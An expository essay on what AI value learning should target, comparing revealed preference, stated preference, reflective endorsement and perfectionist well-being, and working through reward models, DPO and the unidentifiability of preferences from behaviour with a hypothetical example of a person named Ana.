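# Autonomous Endorsement and Revealed Preference as Bases for Learning Human Values

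## What people choose, what they endorse and what is good for them

AI developers need some account of what people value, and they base it mostly on what people do and say. A recommender system, which picks the next video or song, learns from clicks and viewing time. Companies that build chatbots ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model whose scores for new answers guide the chatbot's training. Both methods rely on preferences, either revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices, or stated preferences, which people report when asked.

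Philosophers of well-being describe other things a system could aim at. One is endorsement, a person's own judgement that an activity or way of living is worth having in their life. Another is what is good for the person, whether or not they want it. Some theories combine the two and hold that a life goes well when a person develops their natural strengths and autonomously endorses doing so. An endorsement is autonomous when it is informed, open to reflection, and not the product of manipulation or a lack of alternatives. Preferences, endorsement and a person's good often coincide, and the choice between them matters when they differ.

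### Theories of well-being

Well-being is what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value using the example of a charitable donation. The donation may be morally good and good for those who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Well-being also differs from what is useful only as a means, such as money. One can ask how well a person is doing at a particular moment or over a whole life, and the answers may differ.

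Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of well-being into three kinds, and most philosophers still use his division. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they most valued while hiding from them that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

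Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory's current dominance to welfare economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which choices could reveal. Philosophers have revised the theory in response to a series of counterexamples. Its simplest version counts whatever a person wants now, which implies that an adolescent who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would benefit from doing so. Counting satisfied desires over a whole life avoids that result, but it implies that people would benefit from a drug Parfit describes, which is free and gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning that the user can always satisfy. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life solves the drug case, but not the case of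 a monk who has lived in the monastery since early childhood and stays because he cannot picture life as a cook or a gardener. Theorists therefore turn to what people would want if they were fully informed. John Rawls's example of a mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass at Harvard challenges this version. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Others conclude that the theory gets the order of explanation wrong, since people mostly want things because they think them good.

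According to objective-list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. These lists commonly include knowledge and friendship, and can include autonomy. Critics call such lists elitist. A defender can answer that a theory may be both elitist and true, and that even if something is good for a person, it does not follow that anyone may impose it on them.

Perfectionism adds an explanation of why things belong on the list of what is good for people. Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success*, defines it as the view that well-being consists in developing and exercising central human capacities, and then criticises it. He argues that perfectionists arrive at a plausible list only by consulting one at every stage of building their theory, so the list cannot count as support for the theory.

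Hybrid theories hold that something is good for a person only if it is objectively good and the person has a favourable attitude to it. This answers the worry that a person might feel nothing at all for a supposed good. In Robert Adams's version, a good life consists of enjoying what is excellent. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper that urges developers to build AI for human flourishing, does not adopt a single theory and treats flourishing as an interaction of several elements.

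The view that joins natural strengths to autonomous endorsement is a hybrid of this sort. No single school holds it, and its parts come from several writers. The perfectionism comes from Thomas Hurka and Richard Kraut, though Hurka treats a person's liking for an activity as a bonus, not a condition of its value. Theories of self-fulfilment add that the nature a person fulfils may be their own and not only that of the species. Peter Railton raised the problem of goods that alienate the people they are meant to benefit, Ronald Dworkin argued that a life someone fails to endorse lacks integrity, and Joseph Raz held that endorsement turns something valuable in general into something good for a particular person. The closest statement of the combined view is in a doctoral thesis, *The Nature and Value of Talent* (Robb, 2017), which proposes that developing a talent is good for a person only if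 they endorse the commitments it demands. But Robb offers this only as an amendment to a perfectionism that she otherwise attacks, partly because a gifted violinist, for whom everything comes easily, may exercise less perseverance than a friend who struggles.

### Ana's ten evenings

Ana is a hypothetical person with a clear talent for music. She spends seven of ten evenings on a video feed and three playing the piano. On Sunday, she looks back and is glad she played the piano, and wishes she had done it on more evenings.

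A system learning Ana's values could consult what she chooses, what she says she wants, what she endorses on reflection, or what is good for her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes more finely between AI systems that do what a person instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour shows they prefer, what they would prefer if rational and informed, what is in their interest, and what morality requires. He argues that what is good for people can differ systematically from the preferences they reveal, because of ignorance, addiction or a habit of discounting the future, or because people who have had few opportunities come to want less.

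Ana chose the feed seven times out of ten, which suggests that she prefers it. This evidence is useful because it is plentiful, nobody has to interrupt her to collect it, and each choice used up one of her evenings. But choices show only how a person ranks the options they actually faced. The log doesn't show how Ana would have spent an evening if a friend had come round with a cello.

People may also make choices on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The paper's model divides a user into an impulsive system 1 and a far-sighted system 2. Each item on the feed appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, and when it does, the user moves to the next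 item without considering whether to stop. System 2 wants to continue after each item with probability *q*. Once system 2 wants to stop, further items are worth nothing to it but still use up time.

For example, if *q* is 0.8, system 2 wants five items on average. Suppose each of those is worth 2 units, and the time spent on any item would have been worth 1 unit elsewhere. The average number of unwanted items at the end of a session is *p*/(1 − *p*).

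| Pull of each item on system 1 (*p*) | Average items viewed | Net value of a visit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

As the content becomes more gripping, sessions lengthen while the user gets less out of them. In the last row, a far-sighted user does not open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly quit. They get this result even though they assume the platform only wants to make its users happy, because the platform mistakes longer sessions for greater satisfaction. They also find that with some kinds of content, people watch more because they are getting more from it, so not all engagement is suspect. Ana's seven evenings could be of either kind, and a learner cannot tell which from their number alone.

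Users also cannot easily correct what a system has inferred about their preferences by behaving differently. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who opens a music app for calm music to work to, then lets it autoplay something more absorbing. To steer the app back, the listener has to engage less, even when they would like to keep listening.

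What Ana says she wants depends on who asks and when. If the app asked her late on a Wednesday to rate the clip she had just watched, she might give it full marks and mean it. Over dinner with a former piano teacher, she might say she wants to practise, partly because that sounds better. Both are honest stated preferences, but the rating is about one clip and the dinner conversation is about how she would like to live. A learner that puts them on a single scale will miss this difference.

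Ana's Sunday judgement is an endorsement. Robb describes endorsement as a considered judgement that something is worth valuing, together with an intention to make it part of one's life. She distinguishes it from enjoyment, noting that musicians endorse their training while finding scales mind-numbing. Ana may have been bored for half of each piano evening and still endorse all three. From her endorsement, a learner can infer which way she would change the seven-to-three count, which it could not infer from the count alone, but not by how much. She has not named a number, and she can wish for more piano without regretting all seven evenings on the feed, some of which may have been the rest she needed. Her actual endorsement also differs from the informed preference on Gabriel's list, which is what she would want under ideal conditions that she may never meet.

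Neither Ana's behaviour nor her reports directly show what is good for her, and theories of well-being disagree about it. For a hedonist, the feed was better for her if it was consistently more pleasant than the piano and would stay so over the years. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on which of her desires count. A perfectionist gives most weight to her aptitude, which favours the piano. A hybrid theorist also favours the piano, but on the basis of both her aptitude and Sunday's endorsement. A teacher might notice the aptitude within a few lessons, but a viewing log would never contain it. Aptitude is also only part of her good, since most accounts of well-being, as Gabriel notes, include health, relationships and a sense of self-worth.

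### Evidence and target

Which of these should a system treat as evidence of Ana's values, and which as the target? The target is what the system tries to bring about, and evidence is what it uses to estimate how to do that. The two can differ. A doctor reads a thermometer to learn about a fever, but cooling the thermometer does not treat the patient.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, concede that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, since people want things for other people's sake and hold false beliefs about what will benefit them. They still defend using preferences as evidence of well-being. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, concedes that well-being does not consist in satisfying informed and rational preferences either. On Hersch's reconstruction of the position, in *Can an evidential account justify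 relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, choices are good evidence when people have true beliefs about their options, judge competently what would be good for them, and choose with their own good in view. A smoker who knows she would be better off quitting but lights another cigarette out of weakness of will fails the last condition, as does a hungry man who gives his sandwich to a starving stranger.

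Ana probably meets the first two conditions, since she knows both the feed and the piano and can judge between them. Whether she meets the last is doubtful on any evening when one clip just followed another. A learner that took her choices as evidence could give more weight to the three evenings she decided on than to the seven she may have drifted into. It could not do this if it took her choices as the target, because then her choices could not be mistaken.

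It is hard to know when the conditions hold. Hausman answers that commonplaces are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch replies that the same commonplaces support life-satisfaction surveys and objective measures such as life expectancy just as well, so they give no reason to prefer choices where the measures conflict. Sarch (2015) also finds the defence incomplete, because nobody has yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or better than the other evidence available. Both objections apply to Ana. Her log conflicts with her Sunday judgement, and the log's main advantage is that it is easy to collect, which doesn't make it more accurate.

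More data about what people do or believe cannot establish what a system ought to aim at either, since, as Gabriel argues, people may be mistaken in both. Kleinberg and colleagues had to choose a target before they could build their model, and they stipulated that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. That stipulation is reasonable, and it gives Ana's preferences on Sunday priority over her preferences on Wednesday night.

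Endorsement is the hardest of the four to classify, because it can serve as evidence, as the target, or as one part of the target. Suppose a month later Ana carefully reconsiders, without pressure from anyone, and finds that the piano no longer matters to her. If her endorsement is the target, the system should stop encouraging her to play. If it is only evidence of an objective good, her change of mind is one piece of evidence to weigh against others, including her continuing aptitude. If her good requires both the strength and the endorsement, playing no longer benefits her. The feed has still not become good for her, and the system has reason to look for another strength that she would endorse developing.

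## How preference learning turns choices into a reward, and what it cannot recover

A system that treats Ana's choices as evidence needs a rule for inferring her preferences from them. Economists wrote the first such rules, and AI developers built training methods on them. Every rule assumes something about how well people choose, and in Ana's case a modest change to that assumption reverses the preference the rule infers.

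### Revealed preference in economics

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices alone, without any account of what goes on in a consumer's mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. Earlier economists had explained choices by the pleasure people expected, and later by a mental ranking of the options.

This only works if the choices are consistent. Economists now call his condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. In the version Kops and Tsakas (2026) give in *Choice via AI*, someone who chooses *x* from a set that includes *y* never chooses *y* from a set that includes *x*. If a person meets this condition for every set of options they could face, their choices fit a single ranking from best to worst, which an observer can work out by watching them choose.

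Ana's choices over ten evenings break the condition because she chose the feed seven times and the piano three times, with both available each evening. An economist might reply that she is indifferent between them, but indifference doesn't explain the seven-to-three split. The economist might instead reply that playing after a long day at work is a different option from playing on a Saturday. But if an observer may redescribe the options whenever two choices conflict, no behaviour could break the condition, so meeting it would be uninformative.

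Sensible people break this rule too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Another visitor prefers staying at a friend's house for tea to going home, but leaves when the friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. Erna cares about not taking the last piece of fruit, and the visitor has learned something about his friend from the offer, but neither has changed their mind about apples or tea.

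The economist Amartya Sen also objected that people act on commitments, choosing out of concern for others or because of a promise, a tradition or a view about justice. This makes it hard to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. If Ana's preferences include everything that moves her to act, satisfying them may do her no good, but if they include only what she wants for her own sake, her choices no longer reveal them.

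Hausman adds that choices depend on beliefs. A student may pick law over music because she loves law, or because she loves music but thinks musicians can't earn a living. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (Berneman, 2016) argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew what the person believed, because belief and preference together are not enough to produce a choice. Habit is another plausible cause. Ana may open the feed after dinner because she did so yesterday.

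Some economists don't see this as a problem. Hausman quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who treat maximising utility and choosing as the same thing by definition, which makes a preference just a pattern in behaviour. Guala takes a middle position, treating preferences as dispositions that depend on a person's beliefs, whatever mechanism produces them. Treating preferences as patterns is reasonable if the only goal is prediction. An economist can use the seven-to-three ratio to forecast how people like Ana will spend their evenings without knowing what explains it. A system that acts on Ana's behalf cannot ignore the explanation, because it has to decide whether an eighth evening on the feed would benefit her.

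### Inverse reinforcement learning

AI researchers have mostly stopped requiring choices to be perfectly consistent and instead attribute the exceptions to chance. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the utility the person can expect from *c*, and *β* measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. When *β* is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always picking the best option. Under this model, Ana can prefer the feed and still play the piano on three evenings.

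Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model of this kind to look for the reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies this function, and the system learns to act so as to maximise the total.

The developer first describes the situations the person can be in, the actions open to them, and how each action changes the situation. For Ana, a situation might include how tired she is and how well she plays, and each evening of practice would improve her playing slightly. The algorithm then tries out a reward function and adds up the rewards that each course of action would bring over time. From these totals, the choice model gives the probability that Ana would act as she did. The algorithm adjusts the reward function to make that probability as high as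 possible.

Because the method adds up rewards over time, it can explain choices that bring no immediate reward. If Ana spends an evening practicing scales that bore her, the method can attribute this to the reward of playing a whole piece well in the spring.

A simpler system could just imitate Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list reasons for learning the reward instead: the system may need to do better than the person, or to act in settings where nobody has observed them. An imitator would keep spending seven evenings in ten on the feed, but a system that knew Ana's reward function could help her plan a week she had never managed to plan herself.

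### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Chatbot developers usually have no record of someone behaving well that they could work backwards from. It is easier to ask people which of two answers is better. To turn these comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people had compared in pairs. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

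P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and *β* set to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

The reward model is a neural network that reads a request and an answer and outputs a score. At the start of training, its scores mean little. For each comparison, the training program computes the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The formula then gives A a probability of 0.69, so the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. The program changes the network to lower the average loss over many thousands of comparisons, making larger changes where the model's prediction was further off.

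The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward. Maximising the scores alone tends to produce strange text that scores well, so the developer subtracts a penalty, with weight *λ*, for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. For any fixed scores *r*, the exact optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/*λ*) and rescales the results to sum to one.

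Rafailov and colleagues saw in 2023 that one could run this solution backwards. If scores determine the best probabilities, then the chatbot's probabilities also determine scores. Write π(A) for the probability that the chatbot now gives answer A, and π₀(A) for the probability it gave at the start. Then

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = *λ* × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

The rescaling term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Direct preference optimisation puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, with the same loss. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it makes the same assumption about how the comparisons relate to what people prefer.

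The same formula applies to Ana's evenings. The total loss over ten evenings is lowest when the formula gives the feed a probability of 0.7, which happens when *d*, the feed's score minus the piano's, is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The learner treats this difference as the strength of Ana's preference for the feed.

How a system uses this number depends on *λ*. Suppose an assistant suggests evening activities, and before training it suggests the feed and the piano equally often. With *λ* at 1, it learns to suggest the feed 70 per cent of the time, which matches Ana's record. With *λ* at 0.5, it suggests the feed 84 per cent of the time, and with *λ* at 0.1, more than 99.9 per cent. An assistant that pursues the learned reward this strongly will almost never suggest the piano, although Ana chose it on three evenings out of ten.

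### Revealed, stated and synthetic data

Clicks, viewing time and demonstrations are revealed preferences, while ratings, comparisons of answers and written instructions are stated ones. But comparing answers is also behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an answer to a question can be read either as behaviour or as a report on the person's own mind. Only the second reading gives Ana any special authority about herself.

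The comparisons that train chatbots mostly come from people other than the user. A paid rater who prefers a gentle answer about practice schedules to a strict one is judging what answer would be good for a stranger. Long Ouyang and his colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that their procedure aligned an early GPT-3 model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values more broadly (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*).

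The mathematics does not preserve these differences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that researchers have extended Boltzmann rationality from actions to comparisons and even sentences. A click and a considered judgement can therefore count equally in the loss unless a developer weights them differently.

As of 2026, developers also use comparisons made by models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges pairs of answers against a list of written principles, and its judgments become training data. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes human and synthetic preferences as alternative sources for the same training methods. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 alignment papers published between 2016 and 2024 and found researchers replacing human raters with models because people were expensive, slow or unreliable about their own preferences. Because the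 review covers only research papers from those years, it cannot show how much companies now use each source.

A synthetic comparison is a model's prediction of what a person would say, or its application of a rule, so it is neither a revealed nor a stated preference of anyone. A rule has an advantage for Ana because it can state an aim that no viewing log contains, such as "support what the user would want on reflection". But a model has to interpret the rule, and if that model learned what counts as a good answer from raters' quick comparisons, its judgements under the rule may reproduce theirs.

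### Four explanations of the same ten evenings

The estimate of 0.85 assumed that Ana's choices follow her preferences apart from random noise. Suppose she is also drawn to the feed, regardless of what she prefers, because the phone is in her hand and the next clip starts by itself. If this impulse bias is 1.5 towards the feed and she truly prefers the piano by 0.65, the total is −0.65 + 1.5 = 0.85, and she still spends seven evenings in ten on the feed.

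| Explanation | True preference for the feed over the piano | Effect of how she chooses | Predicted share of evenings on the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but unbiased | +0.85 | None | 0.70 |
| Habit | 0 | Adds 0.85 to the feed | 0.70 |
| Impulse | −0.65 | Adds 1.5 to the feed | 0.70 |
| Perversity | −0.85 | Reverses every preference | 0.70 |

Observing a thousand more evenings would measure the total of 0.85 more precisely, but it would not show how much of that total is preference and how much is bias. This matters because the four explanations call for different help. An assistant should suggest the feed if the first explanation is right, and the piano if either of the last two is. If the second is right, it has no reason to suggest either activity.

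Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They call whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour a planner, which includes all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer wants to split behaviour into a planner and a reward function. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

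This ambiguity is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. Adding a constant to all of Ana's rewards, or doubling them, leaves her ranking of the options unchanged and does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer sees a fully rational person act in enough different settings. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly in every situation, so watching longer would reveal nothing more. A system that acts under this uncertainty can also do badly. They adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever the system does, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

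The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. The paper's main contribution is to show that this fails too. It considers three degenerate pairs, so called because they fit the behaviour perfectly and explain nothing:

- Ana has no preferences at all, and her planner simply produces these ten evenings.
- Each evening, Ana gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she did and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward.
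- Each evening, Ana gets −1 for doing what she did and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that reproduces Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to describe that behaviour. Each degenerate pair needs only that description and a few more lines, so it is about as short as such a pair can be. A believable account of Ana must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Experimenters have found, for instance, that people's bids for goods shift with the last digits of their social security numbers, and that the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. The account must also specify whose judgement of irrationality it uses, because people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about which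 choices are irrational.

That last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Their result about reversed preferences does not rely on it, but does assume a reasonable programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. We can take any account of Ana, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether Ana loves the piano or hates it.

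The theorem matters in practice because believable explanations of Ana's choices can disagree, not only absurd ones like the claim that she hates everything she does. A friend of hers could reasonably accept either the first or the third explanation in the table, and the two lead to opposite advice.

### When people have conflicting preferences

The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues illustrates the problem in a form that developers of recommender systems would recognise. An impulsive system 1 can keep a user watching after the far-sighted system 2 has had enough. As before, a worthwhile item is worth 2 units, and the time it uses would have been worth 1 elsewhere. One user finds every item easy to leave, and her system 2 wants ten items on average, so her sessions average ten items and are worth 10 units to her. Another user's system 2 wants only five items on average, but each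 item has a five-in-six chance of gripping his system 1. His sessions also average ten items, but they are worth nothing to him.

A platform that sees only session length cannot tell these users apart. Varying the content experimentally doesn't help, because sessions lengthen both when content improves and when it becomes harder to stop watching. If the platform can adjust only how gripping its content is, it will end up putting users in the second user's position. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this case, the content that maximises viewing leaves the user with zero benefit. Making content more gripping increases engagement at the user's expense until the benefit reaches zero, and beyond that point the user would stay away.

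In more realistic cases, content can be both more gripping and more worthwhile. In another of their examples, the user's benefit first rises with engagement and then falls. Engagement is a good guide to benefit until that turning point, but the platform cannot tell from session lengths where the turning point is. A browser extension that re-ranked the feed for the user's benefit would have to guess from the same data.

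Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious way to draw conclusions about welfare from inconsistent choices, without assuming that a person has one true set of preferences. Their 2009 paper *Beyond Revealed Preference* describes each choice by the options available and the conditions in which the person chose, such as the time of day or which option appeared first. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

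By this standard, Ana's log doesn't show whether the feed or the piano is better for her, because she has chosen each over the other. That is a more honest answer than 0.85, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to suggest something. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out some choices, for example where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If an analyst left out every evening on which one clip just followed another, the piano might rank above the feed. But Ana understood both options on those evenings. To leave them out, the analyst needs a view about which conditions make a choice count, and the log does not contain one.

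### Assumptions that would settle the question

One reply is to model people's errors. Some algorithms assume that a person overvalues the present or plans only a few steps ahead, and they estimate the strength of that bias along with the person's preferences. If Ana's impulse bias is known to be 1.5, a learner can subtract it and recover her preference for the piano. But if the true bias is only 0.2, she prefers the feed by 0.65, and a learner that subtracts 1.5 will infer that she prefers the piano by 0.65. More data will reduce the learner's uncertainty without correcting this error.

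Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more principled version. According to the theory of resource rationality, many apparent errors are sensible ways to save effort, such as acting on habit instead of planning. A learner that uses this theory treats a decision as stronger evidence the longer the person thought about it, so Ana's deliberate piano evenings would count for more than evenings that began with a reflex. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this could avoid the ambiguity that simplicity leaves. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered such theories but thought the approach extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it can lead a learner to treat human goals as if they were evolution's. Ana's case raises another difficulty, because a tired person who chooses an undemanding evening may be saving effort wisely, and the theory does not determine how much of her scrolling was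 rest.

Another reply is to collect different kinds of evidence. Suppose Ana leaves her phone in a drawer for a month and plays the piano on two evenings out of three. On the impulse explanation, the drawer removed the bias of 1.5 and exposed her preference for the piano. But an Ana who prefers the feed by 0.85 would behave the same way if the nuisance of fetching the phone lowered the feed's reward by 1.5. The experiment is therefore informative only if we already assume that the drawer removes a distortion and does not create one.

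Asking Ana has the same limitation. Her Sunday statement may have a bias of its own, such as the wish to sound cultured, and momentary approval ratings have errors that field studies of AI use have begun to measure. Each new kind of evidence brings another unknown bias. The learner can combine the sources into an answer once it assumes that one of them is trustworthy, or knows roughly how far to trust it. The added evidence still helps, because the assumption that Ana judges her week fairly on a quiet Sunday is much easier to defend than the assumption that she chooses well at midnight.

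The remaining reply is that some assumption is unavoidable, so developers should state the one they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as choosing well and cannot be learned by observing behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They do not despair, because people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree. People must therefore already share such assumptions, and researchers could try to find the smallest set that works.

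An assumption about structure can help an observer recover a ranking from choices. Kops and Tsakas study a related problem with AI agents, whose recommendations depend on both how they rank the options and how they interpret the request. Asked for an economics paper on political polarisation, an agent might suggest one from a political science journal. An observer of the recommendations usually cannot recover the ranking, and every recommendation may suit the user even if the agent's ranking differs from hers. If the agent never confuses which categories contain which others, the observer can recover both the ranking and the interpretation. There is no agreed condition of this kind for people. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption that a developer could state openly and a user could dispute.

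### What a correct reward would still leave out

Even if a learner recovered Ana's reward function exactly, it might still be the wrong kind of thing to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the prevailing approach preferentist and identify four theses in it: that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences; that rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility; that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that one serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. Few researchers defend all four, but most methods rely on at least two.

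A review by Smart and colleagues indicates how common the approach is. They started from four influential papers, three of them about learning from human feedback, and collected 576 papers that cited them. From the most cited of these, they kept the 94 that dealt substantively with values, and at least two team members read each one. Of the 94, 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9 per cent worked from principles. About 79 per cent did not define values, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation.

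Some of this was to be expected because the search began with the founding work on preference learning, and papers that cite that work will often use preference learning. The readers agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, so that finding seems fairly reliable for the papers they chose. They also report that 53 per cent of papers treat values as unchanging, but they agreed on that question only about half the time, so the figure deserves little weight.

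Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to representing values as preferences, first because a reward function gives every option a score, which makes any two options either equal or ranked. People sometimes cannot compare options this way. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. This can also happen with less dramatic choices. Li reports a study with two experiments on decision-making in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. A learner that gives each option a single score will record a firm ranking that such a person does not have.

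The usual formula also scores each action in each situation separately and adds up the scores, which makes it awkward to represent the value of keeping a promise or of a life that makes sense as a whole. Developers can include the relevant history in the description of the situation, but only if they know in advance which parts of the past matter. Ana may want to keep playing because she began at seven and does not want to be someone who gave it up. A score for tonight's practice would miss that reason unless the description included her years of playing.

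The most serious objection to preference learning is that a preference does not reveal the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people work out their preferences from values such as beauty, honesty and health. They propose modelling a decision in stages, in which the person judges the options by each value separately, weighs these judgements against one another where possible, and then chooses. They also propose that AI systems should follow norms agreed for their role instead of anyone's preferences.

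It is less clear how far the objection applies to current systems. The comparisons that developers collect rarely include reasons, but their networks are also trained on a great deal of human writing, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that language models may have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean. A chatbot could therefore make a good guess at why people play the piano, though only about people in general. Suppose Ana's piano breaks and the repair will take two months. If she plays for the music, she might like to borrow a guitar. If she plays to get away from screens, a walk would do. If she plays because she was once very good at it, she may want to rent another piano at almost any price. A preference of 0.65 for the piano over the feed is consistent with all three reasons, but an assistant could ask her which is true.

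## Well-being as the development of natural strengths

Perfectionists think playing the piano could be good for Ana, whatever her reason for playing, because it develops a capacity she has by nature. To say what is good for her, they need to know what she could become good at, and they can't learn this directly from her choices or her reasons.

### From a creature's nature to its good

Dorsey starts *Prudential Perfectionism* by comparing himself with his cat. Play and hunting birds are good for the cat, while successful projects and close relationships are good for him. Part of the explanation must be that they are different kinds of creature, with different capacities. Perfectionists generalise from this, saying that any creature's good consists in developing the capacities characteristic of its kind and exercising them excellently. Aristotle argued similarly that the function of a human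 being is activity guided by reason, so a good human life consists in doing that activity well.

Von Kriegstein explains that turning this idea into a theory of human well-being takes three steps. The perfectionist first asserts the principle for human beings, then gives a test for which capacities are central and lists those that pass it. Finally, the perfectionist explains what developing and exercising each capacity involves. For example, if theoretical reason is central, and exercising it well means forming many true, justified and connected beliefs, then knowledge is good for people. If the will is central, and people exercise it through intense effort, then difficult achievements are good for them too.

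The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) uses "perfectionism" in a broad sense for any theory that lists such goods, and in a narrow sense for theories that ground them in human nature. The narrow kind fits the common judgement, mentioned in Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity*, that a life goes badly when someone wastes their powers. It also gives a reason not to plug into the experience machine, since a person inside it only seems to be using those powers.

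### Versions of perfectionism

Thomas Hurka argues that certain physical capacities, along with theoretical and practical reason, are essential to human beings, meaning that no human could lack them. He thinks people should develop these capacities as far as possible while keeping a balance between them. He writes that a scientist's talent "is what is best in her", and he holds that the greater a talent is, the more pressing the duty to develop it. Hurka presents this as a theory of what is good in general and rejects the idea of something's being good *for* a person, so philosophers who use his theory as an account of well-being are adapting it.

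Robb quotes Richard Kraut's example of a young man whose talents make medicine the best career for him. On Kraut's view of well-being, the young man should want this career because it would be good for him, and it would be good for him even if he did not want it. But Kraut also thinks that people flourish only when they enjoy using their powers, so medicine would be good for the young man only if he came to enjoy practising it. Kraut adjusts his account of human development and his judgements about good lives until they fit together, whereas stricter perfectionists try to derive what is good from a neutral description of human nature.

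Alan Gewirth's book *Self-Fulfillment* (1998) distinguishes two ways of fulfilling oneself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, aspiration-fulfilment aims "to satisfy one's deepest desires", and capacity-fulfilment aims to make the best of oneself. Someone with Ana's ear for music whose deepest wish is to play professional football could have a great deal of one kind of fulfilment and little of the other. Gheaus's 2011 review of the book, also titled *Self-Fulfillment*, explains that the two are compatible because people can aspire to develop their best capacities. Since aspirations can be misguided or evil, Gewirth requires a person's goals to be consistent with reason, which for him includes respecting other people's rights.

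Daniel Haybron defines well-being in terms of the individual's own nature. In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008), he argues that well-being consists in self-fulfilment, which consists partly in authentic happiness. By happiness he means a person's overall emotional condition, which is more than pleasant feelings. He counts people's emotional natures as part of who they are, and he thinks those natures do not always match what people want or value. Someone could therefore get the career they have always valued and still be living against their nature. Aristotle also valued feeling, but he thought it should be subordinate to reason.
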